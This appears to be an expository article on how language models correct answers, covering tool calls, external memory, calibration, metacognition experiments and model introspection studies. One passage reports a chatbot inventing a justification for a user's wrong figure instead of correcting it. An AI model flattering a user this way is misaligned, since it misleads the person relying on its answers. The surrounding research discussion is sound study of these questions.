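# Metacognition, memory and tool use in language model self-correction

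## How a language model can correct an answer

In research on large language models, self-correction means revising an answer that a model has already given. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. These models make mistakes, so developers have connected them to search engines, calculators, stored notes and other models that can supply the right information. A correction can therefore come from quite different sources, and the corrected answer often looks the same whichever source it came from.

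Suppose a user asks a language model what year the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers 1859, the year digging began. It then sends the question to a second model, which replies "1869", and gives the user the new date. The first model may have detected its own error, it may routinely consult the second model regardless of what it has answered, or there may be another explanation. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires experiments and some knowledge of how the system works, especially where the correct date could have been when the model gave the wrong one.

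### Where the correct date can be

The date may have been in the model's weights, the numerical values that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes the knowledge in the weights as probability distributions, not precise records of facts. So a model can have absorbed "1869" from many pages and still produce "1859" on one attempt. A second attempt might then be correct without outside help. For events later than the training data, further attempts can only produce guesses.

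The correct information may also have been in the text of the session. A session is one continuous interaction, and its text includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents the user has pasted in. The context window limits how much of this text a model can process at once. The limit has grown to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in some models, but *AI Meets Brain* notes that models are more likely to overlook material in the middle of a long input than at either end. An encyclopedia article in the session could therefore give the right date in its fortieth paragraph without affecting the answer.

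A language model does not itself remember a conversation. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) represents the model as a function, *f*(*p*) → *a*, which takes a prompt *p* and returns an answer *a* without changing anything inside the model. A chatbot appears to remember the last message because software sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new message.

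When the session ends, its text is gone unless software has saved some of it. An external memory consists of records that software keeps outside the weights and feeds back in a later task or session. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer context window gives the model more to work with at one time but stores nothing from one session to the next. In the Suez case, an external memory might hold a note from last week, when the same user asked the same question and somebody corrected the answer.

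The helper is whatever system the model consults, which is a second model here but elsewhere may be a search engine, a calculator or a person. Helpers and external memories can look alike because software may search both in the same way. *AI Meets Brain* distinguishes them by what they contain. A reference source such as Wikipedia exists independently of the system that consults it, while a memory builds up from that system's own earlier interactions.

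A language model computes its answer only from its weights and the session text. If a date is in an external memory or with a helper, ordinary software has to put it into the session text before the model can use it.

### What happens in a tool call

A language model can't open a connection to another model or run a search. What it can do is produce a piece of output in a set format, which surrounding software recognises as a request. That output is a tool call. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, "The model never runs anything on its own." With a second model as the tool, the Suez case goes like this:

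1. The developer's application sends the model the user's question, along with a list of available tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and the form its input must take.
2. The model produces a tool call: the name of the tool and the question to put to it. Generation then stops.
3. The application reads the call, sends the question to the second model and collects the reply.
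4. The application sends the first model a new request that contains the original messages, the tool call and the reply.
5. The model continues from this longer text. It may write a final answer, or it may produce another tool call, in which case the application goes round again.

For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and the developer sees only the outcome. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour for its models, also in five steps. Van Duijn and colleagues call the code around the model the harness, and treat an "agent" as a model plus a harness.

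Whether a model calls a tool depends on its output, which several things influence. OpenAI advises developers to tell the model in its instructions when to use each function and when not to. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact formats of certain standard tools, and reports that Claude calls those more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. A model can therefore call a tool because of its instructions or training, without having estimated that its current answer is wrong.

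### What happens in a memory read

Reading an external memory can work the same way. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the memory is a directory of files on storage that the developer controls. The model produces a tool call to view the directory, and the application returns a list of file names. The model then produces a call to view one of the files, and the application returns its contents, which become part of the session text. The model also writes records through tool calls. If it saved "Suez Canal opened 1869, not 1859" at the end of one session, a model with identical weights could read that line in the next session and answer correctly at the first attempt. In a sense the whole system has learned something, but without the file the model would perform as it did before.

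A model often reads its memory because it was instructed to. When a developer switches on the memory tool, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction, in capital letters, that the model should always view its memory directory before doing anything else. A read at the start of a task is therefore poor evidence that the model detected a gap in its knowledge.

Other products leave more of the work of remembering to software. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories that are stored separately from the chat history, so deleting a conversation may not delete what ChatGPT saved from it. Early versions wrote these memories during the conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process now assembles memories from many past conversations. A useful record can therefore appear in a later session even if the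 model did not choose to save it in the earlier one.

### Correction from inside and from outside

Researchers use "self-correction" both strictly, for a model that refines its own answer by itself, and broadly, for any revision in which the model takes part, including revision after feedback from tools. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, adopt the broad sense and divide the process into three stages. A model generates an initial response. Then comes feedback on that response, and then a refined response that takes the feedback into account. (Some methods skip the explicit feedback and go straight to a revision.)

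Intrinsic self-correction and correction from outside feedback differ at the feedback stage. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer without new information from outside. Typically, it receives its own answer with a request to look for mistakes, then a request to fix any it found. If the Suez model changed 1859 to 1869 this way, the correct date must have come from its weights or from text already in the session. Correction from outside feedback adds new information, which may be a program's output, a search result, a person's comment, or another model's reply. Researchers disagree about whether intrinsic self-correction works, and the answer depends largely on how experimenters arrange the feedback.

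The Suez case is an example of outside feedback, specifically what Kamoi and colleagues call cross-model correction. They exclude it when they ask whether a model can improve its own answers, because the second model may be supplying all of the improvement. They also ask that the initial response be the best possible, using any information that will be available during correction. If the first model could have consulted the second before answering, the improvement from 1859 to 1869 mostly measures the value of having a second model rather than an ability to correct mistakes.

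Even intrinsic self-correction usually runs inside a harness. In Self-Refine, software prompts one model separately to generate an answer, comment on it and refine it. The software prompts the model to look for errors whether or not there are any. Van Duijn and colleagues say it is debatable whether the model or the harness does the "self-reflecting" in such a system.

### Monitoring and control

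If a model detected its own mistake and acted on it, psychologists would call this metacognition. The term comes from John Flavell's work in the 1970s, and Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens developed the idea into a general framework in 1990. Metacognition is a loop of monitoring and control. Monitoring is a system's assessment of its own knowledge or performance, such as an estimate that the answer it just gave is probably wrong. Control is the use of that assessment to choose what to do next, such as answering anyway, declining to answer, checking, or asking someone. A student who senses that she hasn't mastered a chapter and goes back to it is doing both.

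Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. A model might have an internal signal that the date 1859 is doubtful and still give it to the user, which is monitoring without control. A harness that forwards every answer to a second model produces many corrections without any monitoring by the first model. The loop may also run through the system as a whole, as van Duijn and colleagues suggest. For example, a separate program might detect inconsistencies and trigger a check.

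Papers on language models often use the word more loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition and a range of incompatible usages. Li and colleagues, whom the survey cites, define metacognition as the ability to evaluate competence from internal representations, which a model could do without changing its behaviour. Fleig-Goldstein, by contrast, defines "meta-reflection" by a change of strategy when a task's constraints change, and requires observable signs of it. For Lu and colleagues, "metacognitive confidence" is a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true, so a model that was entirely sure of 1859 would have high metacognitive confidence. Liu and colleagues also observe that many papers apply the term "metacognition" to any reflection on an output followed by a revision. On that usage, the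 Suez case might count as metacognition before anyone had investigated its cause. Under the more demanding psychological definition, an experimenter has two separate things to look for.

### Calibration and discrimination

Studies of monitoring usually start from a confidence score for each answer. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes two main ways to get one. An experimenter can ask the model how sure it is or compute a score from the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. The two methods can give different scores for the same answer.

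Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination, which many papers call metacognitive sensitivity, is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. For example, suppose models A and B each answer four questions and get two right.

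| Question | Answer | Confidence of model A | Confidence of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | Right | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | Wrong | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | Wrong | 50% | 99% |

Model A reports 50% confidence on every question and is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its scores are useless for picking out the errors. Model B follows an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). It is grossly overconfident, with an average confidence of 99.5% and an accuracy of 50%, but its scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

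The two faults have different consequences for a system that can consult a helper. Suppose the system does so whenever its confidence falls below 80%. Model B never consults the helper, so both of its errors remain. If the threshold is raised to 99.5%, it consults the helper on exactly the two questions it got wrong. Model A will consult the helper on all four questions or none, whatever the threshold. An engineer with some test data can often repair bad calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but rescaling doesn't help if the scores carry no information about which answers are wrong.

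The usual measure of discrimination is the type 2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. "Type 2" refers to judging one's own answer, while answering the question is the "type 1" task. Model A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and model B scores 1. If a third model gave 90% and 60% to its two right answers and 70% and 20% to its two wrong ones, the right answer would have the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC would be 0.75. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that only the ranking of the scores matters, so the AUROC does not measure calibration. Real models can also discriminate between right and wrong answers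 while being poorly calibrated. In an example from Steyvers and Peters, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

AUROC can mislead when researchers compare models, because how well a model tells its right answers from its wrong ones depends partly on how good it is at the task. A higher AUROC may therefore reflect only greater skill. For tasks with two possible answers, Servajean and Servajean recommend a correction from psychology. It estimates the task ability that an ideal judge would have needed to produce the model's confidence scores (meta-*d*′), and divides this by the ability the model actually showed (*d*′). A ratio of 1 means that the confidence scores use all the information available from the task. The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three such tasks, one of which was to judge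 whether a sentence was missing a "the". All three models had some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but their ratios were below 1 on every task.

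## What each explanation predicts

When a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one, tool use, memory, metacognition and knowledge seeking can look like four competing explanations. For the most part they answer different questions about the same event:

- Through what channel did the correct information come? A tool call is one possible channel. The weights and the text already in the session are others.
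- Did the information persist from an earlier session? If it did, the system used an external memory.
- What triggered the request? If the model estimated that its answer was probably wrong and asked for help because of that estimate, the trigger was metacognitive. An instruction to check every date would be a different trigger.
- Who chose what to find out? In self-directed knowledge seeking, the model identifies a gap in its own knowledge and chooses what to look up in order to fill it. A harness that forwards every question word for word leaves the model nothing to choose.

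Suppose the Suez model doubts its answer of 1859, calls its memory tool, opens a file about canals from the list and finds the date a user supplied last week. This correction involves tool use, memory, metacognition and knowledge seeking. If the model opened the same file only because of a standing instruction to read its memory, the tool call and the stored record would be the same, but the correction would not require metacognition or knowledge seeking.

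A session log usually shows which channel the information came through and whether it came from an earlier session. It shows much less about what triggered the request and whether the model chose what to ask. To find that out, experimenters generally have to change something and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

### Why a higher score is not enough

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right unaided, and a helper is right 90% of the time on any question. The model consults the helper on 50 questions and always uses its answer. The model's final score depends on which 50 it picks.

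| Questions the model asks about | Right answers from the helper | Right answers without the helper | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random (on average, 20 it would miss and 30 it knew) | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| All 40 it would miss and 10 it knew | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| 10 it would miss and 40 it knew | 45 | 20 | 65 |

The helper contributes 45 right answers in every case, so the score varies only with how well the model does on the 50 questions it answers itself. In the bottom row, the model sends the helper about two thirds of the questions it would have answered correctly and only a quarter of those it would have missed. This targeting is worse than random, but the score still rises from 60 to 65.

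This happens because a good helper does little harm when the model didn't need it. Asking about a question the model would miss adds 0.9 right answers on average, while asking about one it knew subtracts 0.1. With 50 requests, the expected final score is 55 plus the number of requests about questions the model would miss, so more than five such requests will raise the score above 60. Improvement after asking therefore does not show that the model knows which questions it would miss.

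A better test compares the model's score with the score it would get if the same number of requests were placed at random, which here is 75. The number has to match because a model that asked about all 100 questions would score 90 without knowing anything about itself. The experimenter also has to record the model's unaided answers beforehand to know which questions it would have missed.

But even a score of 95 can be misleading. Suppose 50 of the questions are about obscure people, and the model misses 40 of those and none of the rest. Someone who had never used the model could write a rule to ask for help whenever the name is obscure, and that rule would select exactly the 50 requests that lead to 95.

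### Cues of difficulty

Psychologists who study animals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Robert Hampton reviewed experiments in which animals skipped hard tests or looked for more information before choosing. He argued that many of the results had simpler explanations than introspection.

One of Hampton's examples is a 1995 experiment with a dolphin. The dolphin pressed one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when it heard any lower tone. A third paddle let it swap the trial for an easy one. It used this paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to tell from the 2,100 hertz tone. The dolphin may have felt uncertain, or it may have learned that tones in that range seldom earned a reward. To test this, Hampton suggests moving the whole task to a new range, with a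 target of 3,100 hertz. A dolphin that responds to its own uncertainty should avoid the difficult trials immediately, whereas one that has learned which tones to avoid would have to learn again.

Hampton calls a mechanism public if it uses information that an observer could also use. A friend can predict about as well as you can whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. But you have an advantage over a colleague in predicting whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, because you can try to recall it. An obscure name in a question is public information, so one check on a language model is to have a separate program predict the model's errors from the wording of the questions alone. If that program would choose when to make requests as well as the model does, the model's choices are no evidence of monitoring.

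Hampton describes two further ways an animal could skip hard tests without introspection. Animals often hesitate when they don't know what to do, and they could learn to skip a test whenever they have hesitated. Similarly, a model that writes out three candidate dates before answering has put a sign of difficulty into its own session text, which it could then use as a cue. The second way is response competition, in which an animal skips because no answer attracts it strongly enough. A tool call is one of a language model's many possible outputs, so the model might make one simply because no answer has a high probability. Animal researchers address response competition by separating the decision to skip from the test itself. An experimenter could similarly require a model to choose whether to ask for help before it can answer.

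The most demanding experiment in the review is Hampton's own, from 2001. Rhesus monkeys saw an image and, after a delay but before seeing the test, chose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and declining earned a guaranteed but less attractive one. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. On some trials Hampton showed no image, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined. Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation.

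The trials with no image are especially useful because Hampton directly changed what the monkeys could remember. An experimenter can go further with language models by training two copies of a model on different invented facts and giving both the same questions. The wording is identical, so a cue in the wording cannot explain why only one copy requests help.

Some studies of language models have tried to control for cues in other ways. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) used the Delegate Game to test whether models' choices to delegate questions tracked their uncertainty once surface cues were taken into account. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) tested whether models could control internal representations when doing so required information available only to the model. The effects were small and inconsistent across four open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters,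 though more capable models might do better.

Using a cue does not rule out metacognition, though. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, point out that people may rely on external cues when they judge their own knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites research in which people's sense of having memorised something came from shallow cues such as familiarity. It would be odd to require a model to ignore the obscurity of a name when people don't. The test is whether the model's requests still track its errors after controlling for such cues. Subias and colleagues report a consensus, based partly on two decades of adding such controls, that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes.

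The philosopher Peter Carruthers has an objection that better controls for cues would not remove. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) accept that monkeys make flexible decisions, but they distinguish being uncertain from representing one's own uncertainty. On their account, a monkey in Hampton's experiment only needs to have a memory or lack one. If it still has the image in mind, the test looks promising, and if it doesn't, the guaranteed food looks better. They explain information seeking similarly. A hungry monkey that looks for hidden food may be asking itself where the food is, which is a question about the world and not about the monkey's ignorance.

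Carruthers and Williams support this with a 2019 study by Nicholson and colleagues, in which autistic and non-autistic adults did a task modelled on the animal experiments and also rated their confidence explicitly. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. The autistic participants did as well as the others on the animal-style task but worse on the confidence ratings. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that these results would also fit people having two separate kinds of metacognition.

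Low confidence in the answer "1859" might make a language model more likely to call a tool without the model representing the thought "my answer is probably wrong". Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, would call this process executive control and reserve the term metarepresentation for representing one's own mental states. One can reply that a signal already assesses the system's performance if it tracks whether an answer is right and changes what the system does next. Such a signal is enough for monitoring and control as defined earlier, but it doesn't establish that the model has a concept of its own ignorance. Experiments on tool calls alone are unlikely to settle whether it does, and an engineer may not care about the difference, because the model would call the tool on the same questions either way.

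### Predictions under six controls

The table below gives the behaviour to expect if each explanation, by itself, accounted for a model's corrections. "Requests" are requests to a helper.

| Control | Tool-calling habit | Stored record | Cue of difficulty | Monitoring and control | Self-directed knowledge seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the helper | Corrections stop | Corrections continue | Corrections stop; the model may decline questions that look hard | Corrections stop; the model may decline questions it would miss | The model tries another source or states what it still needs |
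| Assign the same number of requests at random | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls, and may fall further if the experimenter also writes the queries |
| Replace the reply with irrelevant text | Corrections stop; requests stay the same | Corrections continue | Corrections stop; requests stay the same | Corrections stop; the model remains unsure | The model asks again or changes its query |
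| Clear or alter memory | No change | Corrections stop, or answers follow the altered record | No change | No change in targeting | The model looks up lost information again |
| Teach the model some of the answers | Requests stay the same | The model still reads the record | Requests stay the same | Requests fall on the taught questions | Requests fall on the taught questions and continue for the remaining gaps |
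| Lower the model's confidence | Requests stay the same | Memory reads stay the same | Requests stay the same, unless the cue works through confidence | Requests rise | Requests rise and still aim at missing information |

Removing the helper and replacing its reply with irrelevant text both test where the correct information came from. They can give different results because replacing the reply still gives the model another chance to answer. If the model corrects 1859 to 1869 after reading a paragraph about rice farming, the date probably came from its weights, and a second attempt was probably enough to produce it.

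Changing the canal's opening date in the file to 1872 tests the role of memory. If the model then answers "1872", it is relying on the file. Experiments with altered memories use the same logic. A memory can also affect monitoring without containing the answer. For example, a note that reads "I often confuse the start of construction with the opening" might prompt the model to check a date. Clearing the note would then change which questions the model sends to a helper, even though the helper supplied the date. In that case, the predictions for memory and metacognition would both be partly right.

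Random assignment shows whether the model's own choice of questions was better than chance, but not why. A model would lose accuracy under random assignment whether it follows cues or monitors itself, so the most important controls for telling the two apart are changes to its knowledge and changes to its confidence.

Teaching the model some answers mainly tests monitoring. If it then asks for help less often on those questions, but just as often on similar ones it hasn't learned, its requests depend on what it knows. Lowering the model's confidence mainly tests control. Researchers can try to do this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations. An increase in requests would show that confidence affects the decision to ask, but confidence could still be a poor guide to which answers need help. The full title of *Nudgeability* (2026) describes such a case,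 in which reasoning models follow confidence signals "without tracking their own competence". A convincing case for metacognition needs to show that requests depend on both the model's knowledge and its confidence.

Experimenters can also add a penalty for each request. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* set out in advance what different explanations predicted when looking for food took more effort. If the monkeys had only learned an association, the extra effort should not have changed how much they looked, or should have changed it equally whether or not the food's location was obvious. Of nine monkeys that had shown metacognitive-like behaviour, five looked less when it took more effort and the location was obvious, but kept looking when the location was ambiguous. The difference was statistically significant for three of the five. With a language model, a penalty for each request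 should likewise reduce unnecessary requests first. A model that follows a good cue of difficulty could also pass this test, so the test works best when experimenters also change what the model knows.

### Uncertainty as a control layer

In the position paper *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (May 2026), Yona, Geva and Matias argue that models need metacognition even when they can look everything up. In their account, tools solve the storage problem, because a model that can search doesn't have to hold every fact in its weights. The control problem remains, because something still has to decide when to search, when to stop and whether to believe the results. They want the model's uncertainty to govern these decisions, as a control layer between the model and the harness. Without that layer, they argue, the harness has to rely on rules about types of question.

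Yona and colleagues focus on intrinsic uncertainty, which is high when the model would be likely to give conflicting answers if asked again. They call a model's expressed uncertainty faithful when it matches this intrinsic uncertainty. A model can be faithful without knowing whether its answer is true, and they consider faithfulness much more achievable than eliminating errors.

Their argument about evaluation fits the 100-question example well. They say that benchmarks that score only the final answer reward successful retrieval without testing whether the model knew why it needed to search. A model that scores 90 by asking about everything looks excellent on such a benchmark. They also want a model to weigh a helper's reply against what it already believes. The model in the example adopts every reply, so it loses four right answers when it asks about 40 questions it knew.

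Yona and colleagues report that AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, tends to fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers in the example follow bell curves of equal width, and the model uses its 50 requests on the questions with the lowest confidence, its final score would be roughly 82 at an AUROC of 0.70 and 88 at 0.85. Both scores are clearly better than the 75 from random requests but worse than the 90 from making a request on every question, which takes twice as many requests.

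So the case for a control layer is strongest when requests take time or money, or when the helper is unreliable. Yona and colleagues claim that today's search agents lack awareness of their uncertainty, citing studies in which agents search too often. But if an agent isn't penalised for searching, frequent searches may be sensible even when it estimates its own errors fairly well. Overuse is better evidence of poor self-knowledge when the agent has a reason to search less.

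Confident errors are a harder problem for the position. If the Suez model answers "1859" every time, its intrinsic uncertainty is low, so nothing triggers a search by the control layer. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. A crude rule to check every date would catch this one, so a developer who cares a great deal about dates might want the rule as well as the control layer.

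Working systems already use uncertainty in this way to some extent. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes UALA, a method in which a model drafts an answer and calls a tool only if the answer's semantic entropy exceeds a threshold. Semantic entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. Other methods train the model to decide whether to call a tool. Zhang and colleagues note that most of these methods govern whether to call a tool but do not handle errors in what it returns. They therefore leave out the part of the control problem that concerns what to trust.

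UALA shows that uncertainty can govern tool use, but its developers built that connection, so it does not show whether an ordinary model would make the connection itself. Liu and colleagues report that models often fail to adapt their behaviour even when information that predicts their performance is present. Yona and colleagues warn that training could produce an imitation of the ability they want, because a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions a rare entity. This is the dolphin problem again, and changing the model's knowledge while keeping the question the same would help to detect it.

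### Self-correction as a learned pattern

*Position* (Park, June 2026), a paper on memory and artificial general intelligence, is more sceptical about what models are doing now. It compares training to the way people form habits, gradually and over many repetitions. In Park's view, metacognition depends on explicit memory, which in humans relies on the hippocampus, can store an event after a single exposure, and keeps track of context. A person may remember reading the Suez date in a particular book, whereas a model's weights contain no comparable record of where its knowledge came from. Park sees this as a reason models have trouble separating what they know from what they don't.

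Park acknowledges that recent models do well at self-correction and confidence calibration, but argues that these abilities differ from human metacognition. Park reads Turpin and colleagues (2023) as evidence that a phrase such as "I will think again" is a pattern that training has rewarded and does not reflect what the model knows. Park takes Kadavath and colleagues (2022) to show that models can evaluate their own answers only within a limited range of material, and Huang and colleagues (2024) to show that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside help.

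"Learned pattern" could mean two different things. A model might have learned to produce the words of self-correction whenever the situation calls for them, whether or not it has made a mistake, which would be a habit with no monitoring. Or it might have learned to estimate whether an answer is wrong and to revise accordingly. Park's conclusion is closer to the second, since it describes a model that "estimates the accuracy of generated text and utilizes that result as context". Under the definitions used here, that is monitoring followed by control. It still counts if the model learned it from data, since students learn to check their work too.

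There is some evidence that models do not revise purely out of habit whenever they are asked to check an answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers that it had not produced and asked it to verify them. The model changed the answer on 75% of trials with hard foils, which were the most plausible wrong answers, 93% with easy foils and 99% with unrelated ones. Its average stated confidence in the foils fell in the same order, from 0.31 to 0.12 to 0.06. If the model revised only out of habit, we would expect similar revision rates for all three types.

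The result is weaker as evidence of self-knowledge. Plausibility depends partly on information available to other models, so another model might judge the same foils just as well. All the foils were also wrong, so the result doesn't show how often the model changes right answers, which a full test of targeting needs to include.

In Park's most interesting example, a model doesn't use knowledge it has. ChatGPT-5 correctly stated that a building in the video game *StarCraft* costs 200 units of gas. When the user then asked a question that assumed a cost of 150, the model invented a justification for 150 instead of correcting the user. This is a single exchange with a model OpenAI has since replaced, so it illustrates this kind of failure but doesn't show how common it is.

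Park also argues that retrieval can't provide metacognition, because a model has no information about what its database contains until software puts the contents into its context window. This describes a system that inserts passages automatically well. It applies less well to a model that can list its memory files, though even that takes a tool call. A person can often sense that they know a name before they recall it, but a file directory gives a model no similar signal about records it hasn't opened.

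Park's view is difficult to test on familiar tasks. Park says that developers add their models' failures to later training data, so success on a task that once caused trouble may only reflect broader training. Such a success would therefore be weak evidence against Park's view, though a failure would still support it. Park proposes deliberately leaving a skill out of the training data instead. If a model had learned addition and the definition of multiplication but had never seen multiplication problems, success at compound multiplication would be strong evidence of explicit memory.

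Researchers could test self-correction in a similar way by leaving out all examples of checking and revising in one field, then measuring whether the model's requests for help in that field track its errors. If the requests did track its errors, it would be hard to argue that the model was repeating a pattern it had learned for that kind of question. If they didn't, Park's account could explain the result, and so could Yona and colleagues' view that models already have usable confidence signals but don't act on them faithfully. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to look inside the model for a signal that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones in the new field. If they found one, the model would be failing at control, and if they didn't, the problem would more likely be in monitoring.

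## What transcripts and self-reports can show

Suppose the Suez model answers "1859", writes "I am not sure, let me check", consults the second model and then answers "1869". The model may have written "I am not sure" because it estimated that 1859 was doubtful, which would be monitoring, or because it learned from its training text that people write such sentences before they look something up. If the user asks afterwards why the answer changed, the model can construct a plausible explanation from what is already in the session.

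A sentence like "let me check" might cause the check without reporting anything about the model's internal state. Once the sentence is in the session text, a tool call is a natural way to continue, whatever that state was. Experimenters can test this by inserting sentences about confidence into a model's reasoning.

### What a log can settle

A complete log contains, in order, all the text that software sent to the model and everything the model produced. It shows whether the model called a tool, what it sent, what came back, whether it opened a memory file, and whether "1869" was in the session before the model gave that answer. It also shows whether the model had a standing instruction to check dates. The conversation on a user's screen is often incomplete because it may leave out the developer's instructions and any memories that software inserted.

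Even a complete log doesn't show why the model asked, or whether a second attempt would have produced 1869 without the reply.

Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't reliably reveal what the transcript leaves out. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model worked out an expression containing a square root, the steps it described matched the ones it had used. When it added 36 and 59, it used several mechanisms at once, including one for sums near 92, but described steps it had not used. Someone with only the two transcripts couldn't have told which description was accurate.

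### Privileged access

In 2025, Song, Lederman and colleagues argued that a self-report counts as introspection only if the model has privileged access to what it reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* explains that, under this criterion, the report has to be more reliable than anything a third party could work out with the same amount of computation or less. This is Hampton's distinction between public and private information, applied to what a model writes about itself.

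*In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a test of this by Song and colleagues. Earlier work had found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Song and colleagues asked for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. The model generally reported a high temperature after the crazy sentence and a low one after the factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that saw the same text could infer the temperature just as well.

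The same test would work for statements like "I am not sure". Suppose a second model saw only the questions and the first model's answers. If it predicted the errors as well as the first model's expressions of doubt did, those expressions would not show privileged access. They could still help someone who only wants to know which answers to double-check.

### Concept injection

Most self-reports are hard to check because nobody knows what the model's internal state was. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem by creating the state. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations on the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". This gave a vector that represented bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject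 "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so that the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength of injection. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" is unlikely to explain its successes.

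The success rate depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. In ordinary use nobody warns a model that its activations may have changed, so the 20% figure probably overstates how often a model would notice a change unprompted.

In another experiment, closer to error detection, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for that word into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its judgment depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on how odd the word looked.

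Models seldom volunteer this kind of report. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tampered with the output of 19 models while they were writing. In every model, surprisal, a measure of how improbable the text is according to the model, rose after the change. Yet almost none reported tampering, and those that mentioned something odd wrongly attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

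### What the models are detecting

Two studies from March 2026 repeated the injection experiment on models with public weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined the internal workings of smaller models, and also tested Gemma 3 27B after removing the direction in its activations that produces refusals. The rates for Qwen and Llama come from the layer where each rate was highest, and exclude incoherent replies.

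| Model | Source | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

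All of these models reported an injection much more often than they could name the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it was "apple" about three quarters of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and then guess.

Their controls give some reason for caution. Zero false alarms in 30 control trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Injection also made Qwen agree with some strange claims. At one of the settings where detection worked best, it said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, reports of injected thoughts were more common than either claim, but at many other layers Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

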